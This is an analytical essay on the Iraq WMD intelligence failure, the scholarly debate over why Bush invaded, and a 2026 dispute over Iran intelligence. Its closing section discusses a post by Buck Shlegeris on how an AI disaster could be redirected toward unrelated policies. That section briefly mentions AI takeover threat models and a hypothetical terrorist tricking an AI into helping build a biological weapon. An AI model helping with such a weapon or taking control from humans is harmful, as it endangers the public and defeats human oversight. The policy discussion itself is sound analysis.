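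Butler examined the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, which claimed that Iraq could fire some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. He concluded that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was warranted, and that the dossier should have included the agencies' warnings about the limits of that intelligence. Chilcot was harsher about the officials around Blair, finding that neither the intelligence chiefs nor the policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

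In 2008, in the second phase of its inquiry, the Senate committee compared five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell with the intelligence available when they spoke. Most of their statements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreed with the estimate, although they had often left out the dissents and doubts. Their statements about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not agree with it, and the intelligence contradicted their suggestions that Saddam was ready to give weapons to terrorists for an attack on the United States. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the report. Other Republicans complained that the committee had not applied the test to Democrats who had said much the same things in 2002. Some Democrats had certainly done so, but unlike the administration, they did not command the agencies or decide what to declassify.

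Critics thought the earlier findings about pressure were too generous. Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign-policy research institute, said the Senate committee had denied the obvious, since officials had demanded raw reports and set up their own intelligence cell in the Pentagon. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) later found passages in the Robb-Silberman report that seemed to weaken its finding on pressure. The commissioners conceded that analysts' working environment "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". They also quoted a senior intelligence officer on the Energy Department, which doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but accepted that Iraq had one. The officer said this position had "made sense politically".

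The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* goes further and argues that political manipulation also affected the investigations. The delay to the second phase and the limits on the commission support this claim about the timing and scope of the inquiries, but they do not suggest that the investigators misreported what analysts told them.

### Jervis, Pillar and Rovner

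Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, had once written a study for the CIA of its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. In a 2006 article on the Iraq inquiries and in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the official investigators had reasoned badly too. They knew that the estimate was wrong, so they looked for bad habits and found them. But analysts who get the right answer also rely on a government's past behaviour and discount reports that do not fit. To show that a habit caused the error, the inquiries would have had to check whether it was absent from estimates that proved right, and none of them did.

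Jervis thought the agencies' conclusion was the most plausible one available. Saddam had got rid of his weapons and then obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it, even though this prolonged severe sanctions. An analyst who had guessed the truth in 2002 would have had trouble explaining why any ruler would behave like that. Jervis accepted that the analysts' methods were poor, and he thought better ones would have made them much less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq was disarmed. He doubted that political pressure explained much, although he accepted that the atmosphere in 2002 did not encourage second thoughts.

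Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, so he coordinated much of the agencies' work on Iraq. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Analysts knew which papers their superiors would welcome and which they would ignore, and Pillar thought that people in that position adjust their judgments without noticing. Officials also kept asking about al-Qaeda, so analysts spent their time looking for links between it and Iraq. Pillar did not claim that officials ordered analysts to change their findings.

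Pillar's better evidence is that, by his account, no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year after the invasion. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council produced two papers, on its own initiative according to Pillar, about what might follow Saddam's fall. Analysts warned that Iraq was a deeply divided society whose factions would probably fight one another unless an occupying army prevented it. The Senate committee published the papers in 2007. They turned out to be much more accurate than the weapons estimate, but they had no visible effect on the decision to invade.

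The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders interfere with intelligence after they have publicly committed to a policy that faces serious opposition at home. They then need the agencies' authority to win people over, and a visible disagreement with the agencies would embarrass them. He tested this on earlier disputes over Vietnam and Soviet weapons. Bush and Blair were both in this position in the autumn of 2002, and each published an intelligence paper. Rovner regards their pressure as a main reason the estimates became so confident that year.

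These arguments overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. Jervis mostly explains why analysts believed that Iraq was armed, while Pillar mostly explains why their belief had so little influence on the decision to go to war, even though it was central to the campaign to sell the war. Jervis and Rovner do disagree about the certainty of the October estimate.

### The evidence on each side

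The commissioners and their staff interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials, and they reported that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never made them alter a judgement. These denials make it very unlikely that officials gave orders about the estimate. They are weak evidence against Pillar's argument, because someone who yields to pressure without noticing will sincerely deny it. The failure had also humiliated the analysts' profession, and few would want to add that they had given way to politicians.

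The CIA's ombudsman, who investigated complaints of politicisation, told the Senate committee, however, that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in his 32-year career. Three Democratic senators objected that the committee's report did not convey this, and pointed out that officials had announced their own conclusions before the agencies had finished. Kerr gives the example of Cheney, who declared before the estimate was complete that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

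The agreement of foreign intelligence services is Jervis's best evidence. French and German officials opposed the war, so they had every reason to want a reassuring answer, yet they still suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons. But the services' judgments were not independent. German intelligence was the source of Curveball's reports, another European service had supplied the story about Niger, and everyone relied on the same UN records from the 1990s. French suspicion was also weaker than the estimate's flat statement that Iraq "has" such weapons. Foreign agreement therefore helps explain why American analysts suspected Iraq, but it does little to explain why they were so confident.

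Rovner's case and Carnegie's both depend on timing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the difference between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers in 2002. The record differs by type of weapon. The commissioners describe a 1997 assessment in which nuclear specialists found no firm evidence that Iraq had begun to rebuild its programme, so the nuclear judgement did become more alarming. But the CIA had adopted its view of the tubes by the spring of 2001, months before the September attacks. The alarm over biological weapons began even earlier, with Curveball's reports in 2000, when Clinton was still president. Rovner's timing fits chemical weapons best, because analysts concluded only in 2002 that Iraq was producing them again.

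Even that can be explained without politicisation, because the judgement came from pictures of trucks taken after the United States had greatly expanded its satellite coverage. But Washington presumably expanded the coverage because it was thinking about war. If so, policy shaped the estimate by affecting what the agencies looked at, and no one had to pressure an analyst.

The treatment of dissents suggests that poor method was not the whole problem. If carelessness were the only cause, analysts should sometimes have understated the threat, and editors should sometimes have cut alarming phrases instead of doubts. In 2002 the doubts about uranium went into an annex while the claims about the tubes went into the key judgements, and the public White Paper then left out most of the remaining qualifications. Fear of repeating the underestimates of 1990 can explain the placement of the uranium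 doubts and the tubes claims. It is much harder to see how it explains the cuts to the White Paper, since removing a caveat from a public summary does not help anyone find a hidden weapon.

Jervis and others also point to al-Qaeda. Officials pressed harder on that subject than on any other, yet the CIA still refused to endorse a working relationship between Saddam and bin Laden. If pressure alone could change the agencies' judgements, it should have changed that one first. The agencies did give some ground, however. The CIA's head of analysis had told her staff to stretch the evidence, and Tenet publicly denied that the agency's view differed from the president's. The comparison therefore rules out the crude charge that officials could dictate conclusions, but it fits rather well with the subtler charge that pressure reinforced what analysts already believed. People rarely resist pressure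 towards a view they already hold, and the analysts' own beliefs supported the policy on weapons but not on al-Qaeda.

The evidence favours Jervis on why the agencies thought Iraq was armed, and Pillar on what officials asked for, ignored and published. The three-week deadline, the memory of 1990 and the approach of war all affected the same people at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each added to the estimate's excess certainty. But the administration needed certainty, because suspicion alone would have been a much weaker argument for an invasion.

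### The reforms

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly in response to the 9/11 Commission. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, which the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. It also required the new director to assign someone to check the quality and objectivity of analysis. Bush accepted nearly all of the Robb-Silberman commission's 74 recommendations in June 2005. The British government responded to the Butler review by appointing a senior official to oversee standards of intelligence analysis across departments.

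Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in June 2007, contains the rules that most directly address the errors of 2002. It requires analysts in every agency to describe the quality of their sources, state how confident they are and why, and separate what the reports say from their own assumptions and inferences. They must also consider alternative explanations and point out when a judgement differs from an earlier one. A 2015 revision gave numerical meanings to common words for probability, so that "likely" now means 55 to 80 per cent.

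If these rules had applied in 2002, analysts would have had to explain that nearly everything in the section on mobile laboratories came from one man whom no American had questioned. They would also have had to consider whether the tankers at the ammunition depots were there for an ordinary purpose. They would probably still have suspected Iraq, but with much less confidence, which is about what Jervis predicted. The rules are weaker against a shared assumption, since analysts who cannot imagine that Iraq is disarmed will not list that possibility as an alternative.

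An early test came in November 2007, when the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped working on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003. Bush had been warning about Iran, but he allowed the key judgements to be published. He wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. Critics complained that the opening sentence misled readers, because the estimate did not count Iran's continuing enrichment of uranium as part of a weapons programme. Even so, the estimate shows that after 2003 the agencies could reach a conclusion about weapons that a president did not want. The new standards may have helped, but analysts who had just lived through the Iraq failure already had reason to be careful.

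None of this obliges a president to ask for the analysis, read it or describe it accurately. Robb and Silberman wanted officials to press the agencies harder, even at the risk of seeming to inject politics, The Washington Times (2005) reported. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) makes a related argument, that intelligence is useless unless analysts and policymakers work closely together. That is a good reason not to separate them. It also means that protection against misuse depends mostly on what the intelligence chiefs are willing to say when the president is wrong.

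### Iran in March 2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again. Trump said that night that Iran had "attempted to rebuild their nuclear program" and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States (CTV News, *Read U.S. President Trump's statement on Iran in full*). In his formal report to Congress on 2 March, he claimed only that Iran "continues to seek the means to possess and employ nuclear weapons" (The White House, 2026). Two days later he told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

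On 18 March Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, testified to the Senate intelligence committee. Her office had submitted her remarks the night before, and the text is in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). It states that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made "no efforts since then" to restore it. Earth and cement blocked the entrances to the bombed underground sites.

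Gabbard did not read those sentences aloud. According to the transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she instead said that Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage" and was keeping inspectors out of key sites. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026), in Time, reports that Senator Mark Warner asked whether she had dropped the lines because they contradicted the president. She replied that time was running long. That could explain a cut, but not the new passage, which is closer to Trump's account than the one it replaced.

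In her oral statement, Gabbard also added "the IC assesses" (IC meaning the intelligence community) to many claims that the written text had made without qualification. The 2002 White Paper had dropped such phrases. She separated judgement from fact more carefully than the written text did, as the standards require, but left out the judgement that mattered most to the debate.

The testimony does contradict Trump, but less broadly than some headlines suggested, because the written version is about Iran's ability to enrich uranium and Trump spoke of the nuclear programme as a whole. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Gabbard also said Iran "maintained intention" to restore enrichment, which agrees with the letter to Congress. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and her testimony did not cover what had become of it.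 A government worried about that material could argue that the threat was urgent even if Iran had not resumed enrichment. But Trump's claim about two weeks needed much stronger evidence, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said on 3 March that the agency had no evidence of Iran building a bomb.

Other intelligence officials disagreed in public. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned the day before the hearing, saying Iran posed no imminent threat. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told senators that "the intelligence reflects the contrary", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Gabbard declined to take a side and said only the president could determine what was an imminent threat. Senator Jon Ossoff answered that assessing threats was her job. A president must decide whether a danger justifies war, but estimating how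 soon Iran could have built a weapon is a job for analysts. The agencies made that kind of estimate in 2002, though they did it badly.

A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment in 2025 seemed to undercut Trump's use of the word "obliterated", though the CIA soon afterwards reported severe damage (Defense One, 2026). By March 2026 Gabbard's office was using the word too. It suited a claim of past success but was awkward for a claim of present danger. The agencies may simply have reached the same view as Trump, but this is also the sort of borrowing that Pillar would tell people to look out for.

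In 2002 the agencies mostly supported what officials claimed about Iraq's weapons and were wrong, but in 2026 their written assessment conflicted with a central claim, so the case more closely resembles the dispute about al-Qaeda. The assessment could still prove wrong, since analysts have missed hidden programmes before. Senators at least had the text in time to quote it to Gabbard in person, whereas in 2003 the public did not see the dissents until four months after the invasion. By then, however, the war with Iran was 18 days old. Trump had ordered it on his own constitutional authority without asking Congress for a vote, so members had no opportunity to demand an estimate before voting, as they had done in September 2002.

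In August the Wall Street Journal reported that intelligence and other senior officials had warned Trump before the attack about heavy casualties and strikes across the region. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* includes Gabbard, who had left office by August, among those who warned him. Trump had said in March that he was surprised when Iran attacked neighbouring Arab states.

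## Whether the attacks caused the war or supplied a pretext

The American inquiries examined why the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons and whether officials described the intelligence fairly, but none had to explain why Bush wanted a war. Historians and political scientists have argued about his reasons ever since, mostly relying on the same few documents, because the government has released only a fraction of its records.

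Stieb sorts scholars into two camps. The security camp thinks Bush invaded Iraq mainly to protect Americans from another attack. The hegemony camp thinks he did it mainly to keep the United States dominant, and that 11 September gave him the opportunity and the public excuse. Members of this camp disagree about whether his officials valued dominance for its own sake or wanted to use it to spread democracy.

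### Leffler and the fear of another attack

The historian Melvyn Leffler interviewed many of Bush's senior officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) and checked their accounts against declassified American papers, British documents, captured Iraqi files and UN records. He concluded that they had mainly feared that terrorists of some kind would get weapons from Saddam. They also feared that Saddam would escape sanctions, rebuild his arsenal and use it to limit what the United States could do in the Gulf. Leffler thinks power and hubris turned this fear into a war. According to a review in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the apparent ease of toppling the Taliban made officials feel even more powerful.

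Leffler lists the fear of losing the freedom to use force in the Gulf among the defensive motives. But wanting to keep that freedom in a distant region can fairly be described as wanting dominance, so the fear only partly fits the security explanation.

If Leffler is right, officials would have given the same reasons in private as in public, and Bush would have been willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power. The private record supports him fairly well. He cites seven documents from the time in which officials describe their motive as self-defence, and Rumsfeld's reasoning before his trip to Tampa in November 2001 also fits his account.

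Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-6*, debated Leffler's book with him. Richard Immerman, one of the reviewers, had decided not to interview Wolfowitz for his own book because he could not have believed him. He thought Leffler's account "approximates the history that policymakers want to be written". Leffler answered that the documents confirmed what the officials had told him, and that the officials would not enjoy his picture of them as frightened, arrogant and badly organised. Frank Costigliola, who introduced the debate, warned that people who remember feeling afraid may also have felt ambition and excitement, and that over the years they may have misled themselves as well as Leffler.

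James Lebovic, another reviewer, asked why officials so worried about Iraq's weapons showed little concern that Iraqi troops would use them against the invaders, and why the army gave low priority to seizing them. British ministers did discuss that danger in July 2002. The low priority is harder to explain, because an army sent to keep weapons away from terrorists ought to have secured the suspected sites first.

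It is much less clear that Bush would have left Saddam in power. Leffler argues that from August 2002 Bush practised coercive diplomacy, using the threat of invasion to try to make Saddam give up his weapons or leave, and that he chose war only in early 2003, when he decided the threat had failed. Leffler's best evidence is Blair's statement that there would have been no military action if Saddam had complied, and that Bush agreed to this. Neither man expected Saddam to comply. When the inspectors asked for more time in March 2003, just as Iraq was cooperating more, Bush refused. Megan Stewart, who reviewed the book more favourably than the others, therefore thinks regime change was the real goal. Stieb reaches a similar view, and adds that Bush set the standard for successful inspections so high that they were almost bound to fail. Bush's refusal seems stronger evidence than Blair's statement,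 because Blair had good reason to remember the war as one Saddam could have avoided.

### Butt and the show of force

Ahsan Butt, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that the invasion was a "performative war", which a country fights so that others will see it win. In his account, American prestige matched American strength before September 2001, and hardly anyone challenged it. The attacks humiliated the United States, and its leaders worried that other governments would test it. Butt quotes Rumsfeld as saying on the day of the attacks that the country had to bomb somewhere besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong". Iraq suited the purpose because its army was weak, it had few allies, and most Americans already hated Saddam.

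This would explain some otherwise odd behaviour. Soon after the attacks, Rumsfeld suggested to Bush that the United States might strike first somewhere like South America or Southeast Asia, because everyone expected it to strike Afghanistan. Feith later defended the idea as a way to prevent further attacks, but al-Qaeda's leaders were not in South America. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency told Butt that Washington had done little to help the inspectors. Saddam also reportedly offered, through intermediaries, to let thousands of American soldiers or FBI agents search the country. The offer could have been a trick, but a government worried chiefly about hidden weapons would have had good reason to test it.

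Rovner (2019), in *Article Review Forum 110*, reports that neither of the two reviewers of Butt's article found its argument fully convincing. Richard Hanania saw no "smoking gun". The closest evidence was a journalist's account of what Bush and Cheney believed, and the bullet points of 27 November 2001, which are too terse to settle anything. Jeremy Pressman noted that Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had complained since 1997 that the United States was letting its primacy slip, so the attacks confirmed a worry they already had but were more of a revelation to Bush. Butt dates the loss of American prestige to the morning of the attacks, but if Pressman is right, the people who most wanted the war believed it had begun years earlier.

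Hanania also suggested that officials might have wanted to demonstrate strength without knowing it, having persuaded themselves that they were acting out of caution. This would reconcile Butt's theory with the documents Leffler cites, but would also make the theory nearly impossible to refute.

### Democracy, and the limits of the evidence

Several people close to Bush thought he wanted to remake the Middle East. Tenet wrote in his memoir that he doubted WMD were the principal cause of the war, and he listed "democratic transformation" among the other causes. Wolfowitz told the British ambassador in March 2002 that the important thing was to replace Saddam with "something like a functioning democracy". But Hanania notes that Bush began to stress democracy heavily only after the war had started and the claims about weapons had collapsed. Leffler accepts that Bush wanted a democratic Iraq if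 he invaded, but does not think he invaded for that reason. He adds that Rumsfeld, who controlled much of the planning, did not care about democracy there.

Officials who meant to build a democracy would presumably have planned for it, but several officials told Mazarr, for *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* (2007), that Bush's only formal briefing on post-war Iraq lasted an hour. Wolfowitz may have seen little need to plan because he expected Iraqis to choose democracy as soon as Saddam was gone, but Hanania doubts that Cheney or Rumsfeld ever had such faith in human nature.

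The poor planning therefore doesn't help choose between the explanations, because both would lead us to expect it. In Butt's account, a war fought as a performance is over once the enemy's army collapses. Leffler describes an administration in which Bush approved policies without checking whether anyone carried them out.

Scholars also disagree about what individual documents show. On 11 October 2001 Blair told Bush that he had "no doubt we need to deal with Saddam", but that they could devise a strategy for doing so later. Butt thinks this shows that the two had already agreed on regime change. Leffler uses Blair's messages from this period as evidence that neither man was rushing to war.

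For this reason, Stieb doubts that new documents will reconcile the camps. He thinks that studying Iraqi records, the United Nations, or the influence of religion and culture on American officials may be more productive than continuing this debate. He also suggests a compromise, in which the long pursuit of dominance explains the choice of Iraq and the fear after the attacks explains the timing of the invasion. That compromise describes Washington better than it describes Bush, who must have had his own reason for connecting the two motives.

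Stieb observes that politics sharpens the dispute. If the war was an understandable mistake made in a frightening year, American foreign policy needs better intelligence and more caution, but the policy itself needs to change if officials went to war to preserve American dominance.

### Mazarr and the ready-made proposal

Mazarr mostly sets motive aside and asks how the proposal to remove Saddam reached the president and why nobody stopped it. He answers with Kingdon's model of agenda setting.

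In Kingdon's terms, the proposal came from a policy community, a network of specialists who work on one subject and come to share beliefs about it. This community consisted of former officials, writers and exiles who had spent the 1990s calling for Saddam's removal. They attended the same conferences and circulated the same reports of his misdeeds, which reinforced one another's views. Mazarr distinguishes this from groupthink because the advocates had agreed for years before they took office together and had few doubts to suppress. They took office partly by chance. Dan Coats, a former senator, was a candidate for Secretary of Defense before Rumsfeld, and Mazarr thinks Bush might have received very different advice after the attacks from a Pentagon run by Coats and Armitage.

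The attacks were the focusing event that opened a policy window. The evidence about Iraq was the same on 10 September as on 13 September, but before the attacks nobody in government was talking about an invasion. No one had a worldwide plan against terrorism ready, and removing Saddam was one of the few large proposals available. On 28 December 2001 Bush also received a military plan for it from a general who had just won a war with surprising ease.

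Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon describes them, routinely attach old proposals to new problems, so Mazarr sees no need for a conspiracy to explain why Wolfowitz and others kept proposing war with Iraq after hearing that it had no part in the attacks. One former official told him, "Paul took his shot." Mazarr does not excuse this, because he thinks using one enemy's attack to justify destroying a different enemy is very different from attaching a child-welfare clinic to a health bill.

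In Mazarr's account, the decision then emerged without any formal debate on whether to go to war. Rice said there was "no decision meeting". Bush told Woodward that he never asked Powell whether attacking Iraq was the right thing to do. A former official told Mazarr that once a president has decided, people care only about making it happen, and Bush's early hints seem to have been enough. The war's advocates did not want to reopen a question they believed they had settled years earlier.

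This fits the record well on timing, and it explains the bad planning better than any theory of motive. The advocates had spent the 1990s promoting a revolt by Iraqi rebels, who would have governed the country afterwards. When American troops replaced the rebels in the plan, officials still assumed that Iraqis would run the country after the war.

Mazarr's account explains the invasion itself less well, because the advocates had mostly avoided asking for ground troops. Bush also kept the policy window open for 18 months, much longer than one would expect from Kingdon's model.

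The largest gap in Mazarr's explanation is Bush's own choice. Mazarr suggests that the president may have been the most important advocate, and that he leaned towards removing Saddam from the beginning. Yet nobody Mazarr interviewed about the National Security Council's first meeting thought it showed that Bush was anxious to go after Saddam. Bush put off action on Iraq at Camp David in September 2001, then ordered an updated war plan two months later. Advocates were proposing the same target both times, so something else must have changed. It could have been the victory over the Taliban, the anthrax letters or a growing sense of danger, but Mazarr's model cannot be used to determine which. He acknowledges that it has to be combined with theories of how individuals think.

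### A world without the attacks

Scholars in both camps agree that the invasion of Iraq depended on the 11 September attacks. Stieb writes that it is virtually inconceivable without them, and that few analysts dispute this. Before the attacks, the loss of the weapons inspectors in 1998 had led only to four days of bombing, and Bush's officials had still not agreed on an Iraq policy in the summer of 2001.

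A crisis with Iraq could have happened even without the attacks. Iraqi gunners might have shot down an American pilot, or someone might have found a working weapons plant. Bush had said during his election campaign that he would "take 'em out" if he found Saddam developing such weapons, though he quickly explained that he meant the weapons and not Saddam. A crisis like that would probably have led to heavier bombing, but it is hard to see it leading to an occupation, which neither Congress nor the public wanted.

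The attacks therefore caused the war in the sense that it would not have happened without them. This does not show whether they gave Bush a reason or an excuse, because the war would have come at the same time either way.

### President Gore

Frank Harvey, a political scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, thought scholars had blamed Bush and the neoconservatives too readily for the war. In the university's *Gore of War?* (2009), he explained that his test was to "replace Bush with a Gore administration". Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, had lost the 2000 election to Bush. If the war could not have happened without Bush and his neoconservative advisers, there would have been no war under Gore. In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), Harvey argued that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

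Harvey argues that each decision would have made the next more likely. After the attacks no president could have left Iraq without inspectors, and Gore had been in office when they departed. To get them back he would have needed a UN resolution and a believable threat of force, and therefore a vote in Congress and troops in the region. Saddam would have cooperated as grudgingly with Gore as he did with Bush, because he wanted Iran and Israel to think he might still have weapons and did not expect the Americans to fight a ground war. Gore would then have had to attack or back down. Harvey (2012), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, stresses that Powell, Blair and most Democrats wanted this multilateral route, and that Bush took it against the wishes of the hawks around him.

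Dawisha (2013), in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, finds this compelling, and blames Saddam's tyranny above all, since nobody in Baghdad dared tell him he had misread the Americans. He quotes Gore's statement in April 2000 that "We have made it our policy to see Saddam Hussein gone." But he is wrong that Democrats overwhelmingly backed the authorisation of force. Hanania counts about 97 percent of Republicans in Congress in favour and 43 percent of Democrats. A Democratic president could have won over more of his party, though the figures suggest it would have pressed him less to attack.

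Richard Ned Lebow, reviewing Harvey's book, thought that Gore might have concentrated on al-Qaeda and that much of the public alarm about Iraq came from Bush's own campaign. He also warned against taking politicians' statements at face value. Harvey replied that a quick success in Afghanistan would only have freed Gore to turn to Iraq sooner, and that almost no statements by Gore or his advisers suggest otherwise. That goes too far, because Gore warned in a September 2002 speech that Bush's course on Iraq could damage the fight against terrorism. But Gore also called Iraq a serious threat in that speech, and he was out of office, so the speech is weak evidence of what he would have done as president.

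Saunders (2013), a political scientist who studies how presidents choose wars, makes the strongest objection. Gore believed, and repeatedly said, that an invader had to rebuild the country afterwards. Someone who expects a long and difficult reconstruction has a good reason not to invade. Bush disliked nation-building and imagined a short war, so invading seemed to require much less. Mazarr also doubts that invading would have attracted Gore, John McCain or Bush's father, though McCain is an odd inclusion because he had co-sponsored the Iraq Liberation Act.

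Every step in Harvey's argument can be plausible without war being probable. Suppose there are four steps after the attacks: Gore demands inspections, he obtains the authority and sends the troops, Saddam does not fully comply, and Gore invades. If each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of war is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that Harvey needs to be very sure of every step.

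The last step in Harvey's argument looks the weakest. In March 2003 the inspectors were reporting progress and asking for months more, and the Security Council would not approve an attack. A president who had relied on the UN because he believed in it would have found it harder than Bush did to go ahead without it. Harvey makes a much better case that Gore would have threatened Saddam than that he would have invaded. His argument still seriously weakens the claim that a few neoconservatives hijacked American policy, because most Democratic leaders had accepted the premises that made the threat seem necessary.

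### Redirection or mistaken fear

Some findings rest on dated documents rather than accounts of Bush's motives, so they hold whether he acted from fear, pride or hope for a democratic Iraq. The goal of removing Saddam predated the attacks. Within a week of them, White House staff reported that there was no compelling case that Iraq was involved, but advocates of removing Saddam kept pressing for it. No one arranged a serious debate about whether to invade.

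Because redirection can be sincere, it is more useful to look at how an official treated the evidence. Someone acting only out of fear of a weapon will be relieved to hear that it may not exist, and will accept a less drastic way of checking. He will also compare dangers before choosing which to deal with first. If he keeps the same recommendation while his reasons for it change, he probably wanted it for another reason.

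Wolfowitz's record fits redirection on this last point. In September 2001 he argued for attacking Iraq because it might have been behind the hijackings. By March 2002 he was citing Saddam's atrocities and the need for a democracy to the British ambassador. Each reason may have been sincere, but his recommendation never depended on any of them.

Bush is harder to judge. In the autumn of 2002 almost every intelligence service suspected Iraq of having banned weapons, so it was reasonable to demand inspections. By March 2003, though, he could have kept the troops in place and let the searches continue. The CIA had judged that an invasion was the thing most likely to make Saddam help terrorists, so even on the intelligence Bush had, invading was a doubtful way to prevent another 11 September. His refusal to wait looks like redirection, however frightened he was. Evidence that his advisers had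 seriously considered giving the inspectors more time would weaken that judgement, but Prados and Ames found none in the declassified papers.

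## The argument that an AI crisis could be redirected in the same way

In July 2025 Buck Shlegeris asked in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) whether a disaster involving AI could open the way for an old proposal, as the September 2001 attacks did for removing Saddam. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. He writes under his first name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He acknowledged that his research was limited to reading a bit about the war, discussing it with AI systems and talking to one national-security professional, who agreed with him.

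### Which faction a shock helps

By Shlegeris's account, Bush's advisers belonged to several factions before the attacks, and none of them dominated. The faction around the Project for the New American Century gained influence because the attacks roughly fitted its view that rogue states threatened the United States and that the country should use its power. It could gain that influence without anyone showing that Iraq had helped the hijackers. Mazarr's account of the ready-made proposal is similar, but Shlegeris focuses more on who gains influence than on which plan is available.

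The record supports him only in part, since Bush at first turned down the officials who wanted to strike Iraq. When Shlegeris posted *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, one reader pointed out that some of those who pushed for war in 2002 had judged it unwise to remove Saddam in 1991. The attacks therefore changed some powerful people's minds, as well as strengthening those who already wanted war.

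Shlegeris also argues that elites chose the response more than the public did, since Americans did not call for an invasion until the administration began advocating one. Polls support his claim about the war Bush actually fought, because few Americans in mid-2002 wanted to invade without allies.

From this he concludes that an AI catastrophe, even one on the scale of 11 September, might open a policy window for extreme-seeming measures that do not directly address what happened. The faction that benefits might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. In his example, someone misuses AI to do enormous harm, and the disaster empowers people who mainly worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and about AI taking control from humans. Misuse is a different danger from a takeover, because the AI is still doing what a person wants.

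The usual comparison with Iraq has officials using a crisis to justify chip controls, data centres or military AI, but in Shlegeris's example the people who gain influence would mostly want to restrain AI, and many of them work in his own field. They too could be redirecting the crisis. Stronger safeguards on powerful models might help against both misuse and takeover, but a ban on self-improving AI systems would not have stopped a terrorist who used an existing system.

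*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, describes how a disaster could speed up AI development instead of slowing it. In its example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies respond that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies say a smarter AI would have noticed. The page acknowledges that this may be too cynical. Both outcomes are plausible, which suggests that the disaster alone would not determine the policy.

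### What his readers added

David Manheim, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the main lesson was to invest in clear plans for governing AI after a "warning shot", meaning a disaster that reveals a greater danger while leaving time to act on it. He said there was very little good work on the subject.

Manheim's advice is sound, but the advocates of removing Saddam had been doing the same thing since 1998. They had a letter, a law and a scheme for arming rebels ready when the opportunity came. Officials in a hurry are likely to use an existing plan whether or not it fits, and they may also ignore a good one. Another reader mentioned the Future of Iraq plans, which the State Department had prepared with Iraqi exiles for the period after Saddam, and which the Pentagon largely disregarded.

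On LessWrong, a reader quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Someone else replied that existing constraints determine which ideas are available. Fifteen of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, but nobody had a plan to invade Saudi Arabia, because a war there would have cut off oil and wrecked the American economy. Oil was not the only reason, since the Saudi government was an American ally and the hijackers' nationality was weak evidence against it. Still, proposals that would be ruinous to carry out are rarely among the ideas available in a crisis.

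A longer reply on LessWrong put more weight on who holds office. After a shock, Congress, the public and foreign governments become less willing to stop a president, so his and his advisers' ideas, and their competence in carrying them out, matter a great deal. This fits the Iraq record better than the claim about factions does, since Bush overruled Wolfowitz in September 2001 and later adopted much the same aim. It also agrees with Saunders's argument that Gore would have hesitated to invade because he expected a long reconstruction. Still, Bush had been president for eight months before the attacks without settling on an Iraq policy, and who held office mattered so much afterward because the attacks had given him such freedom.

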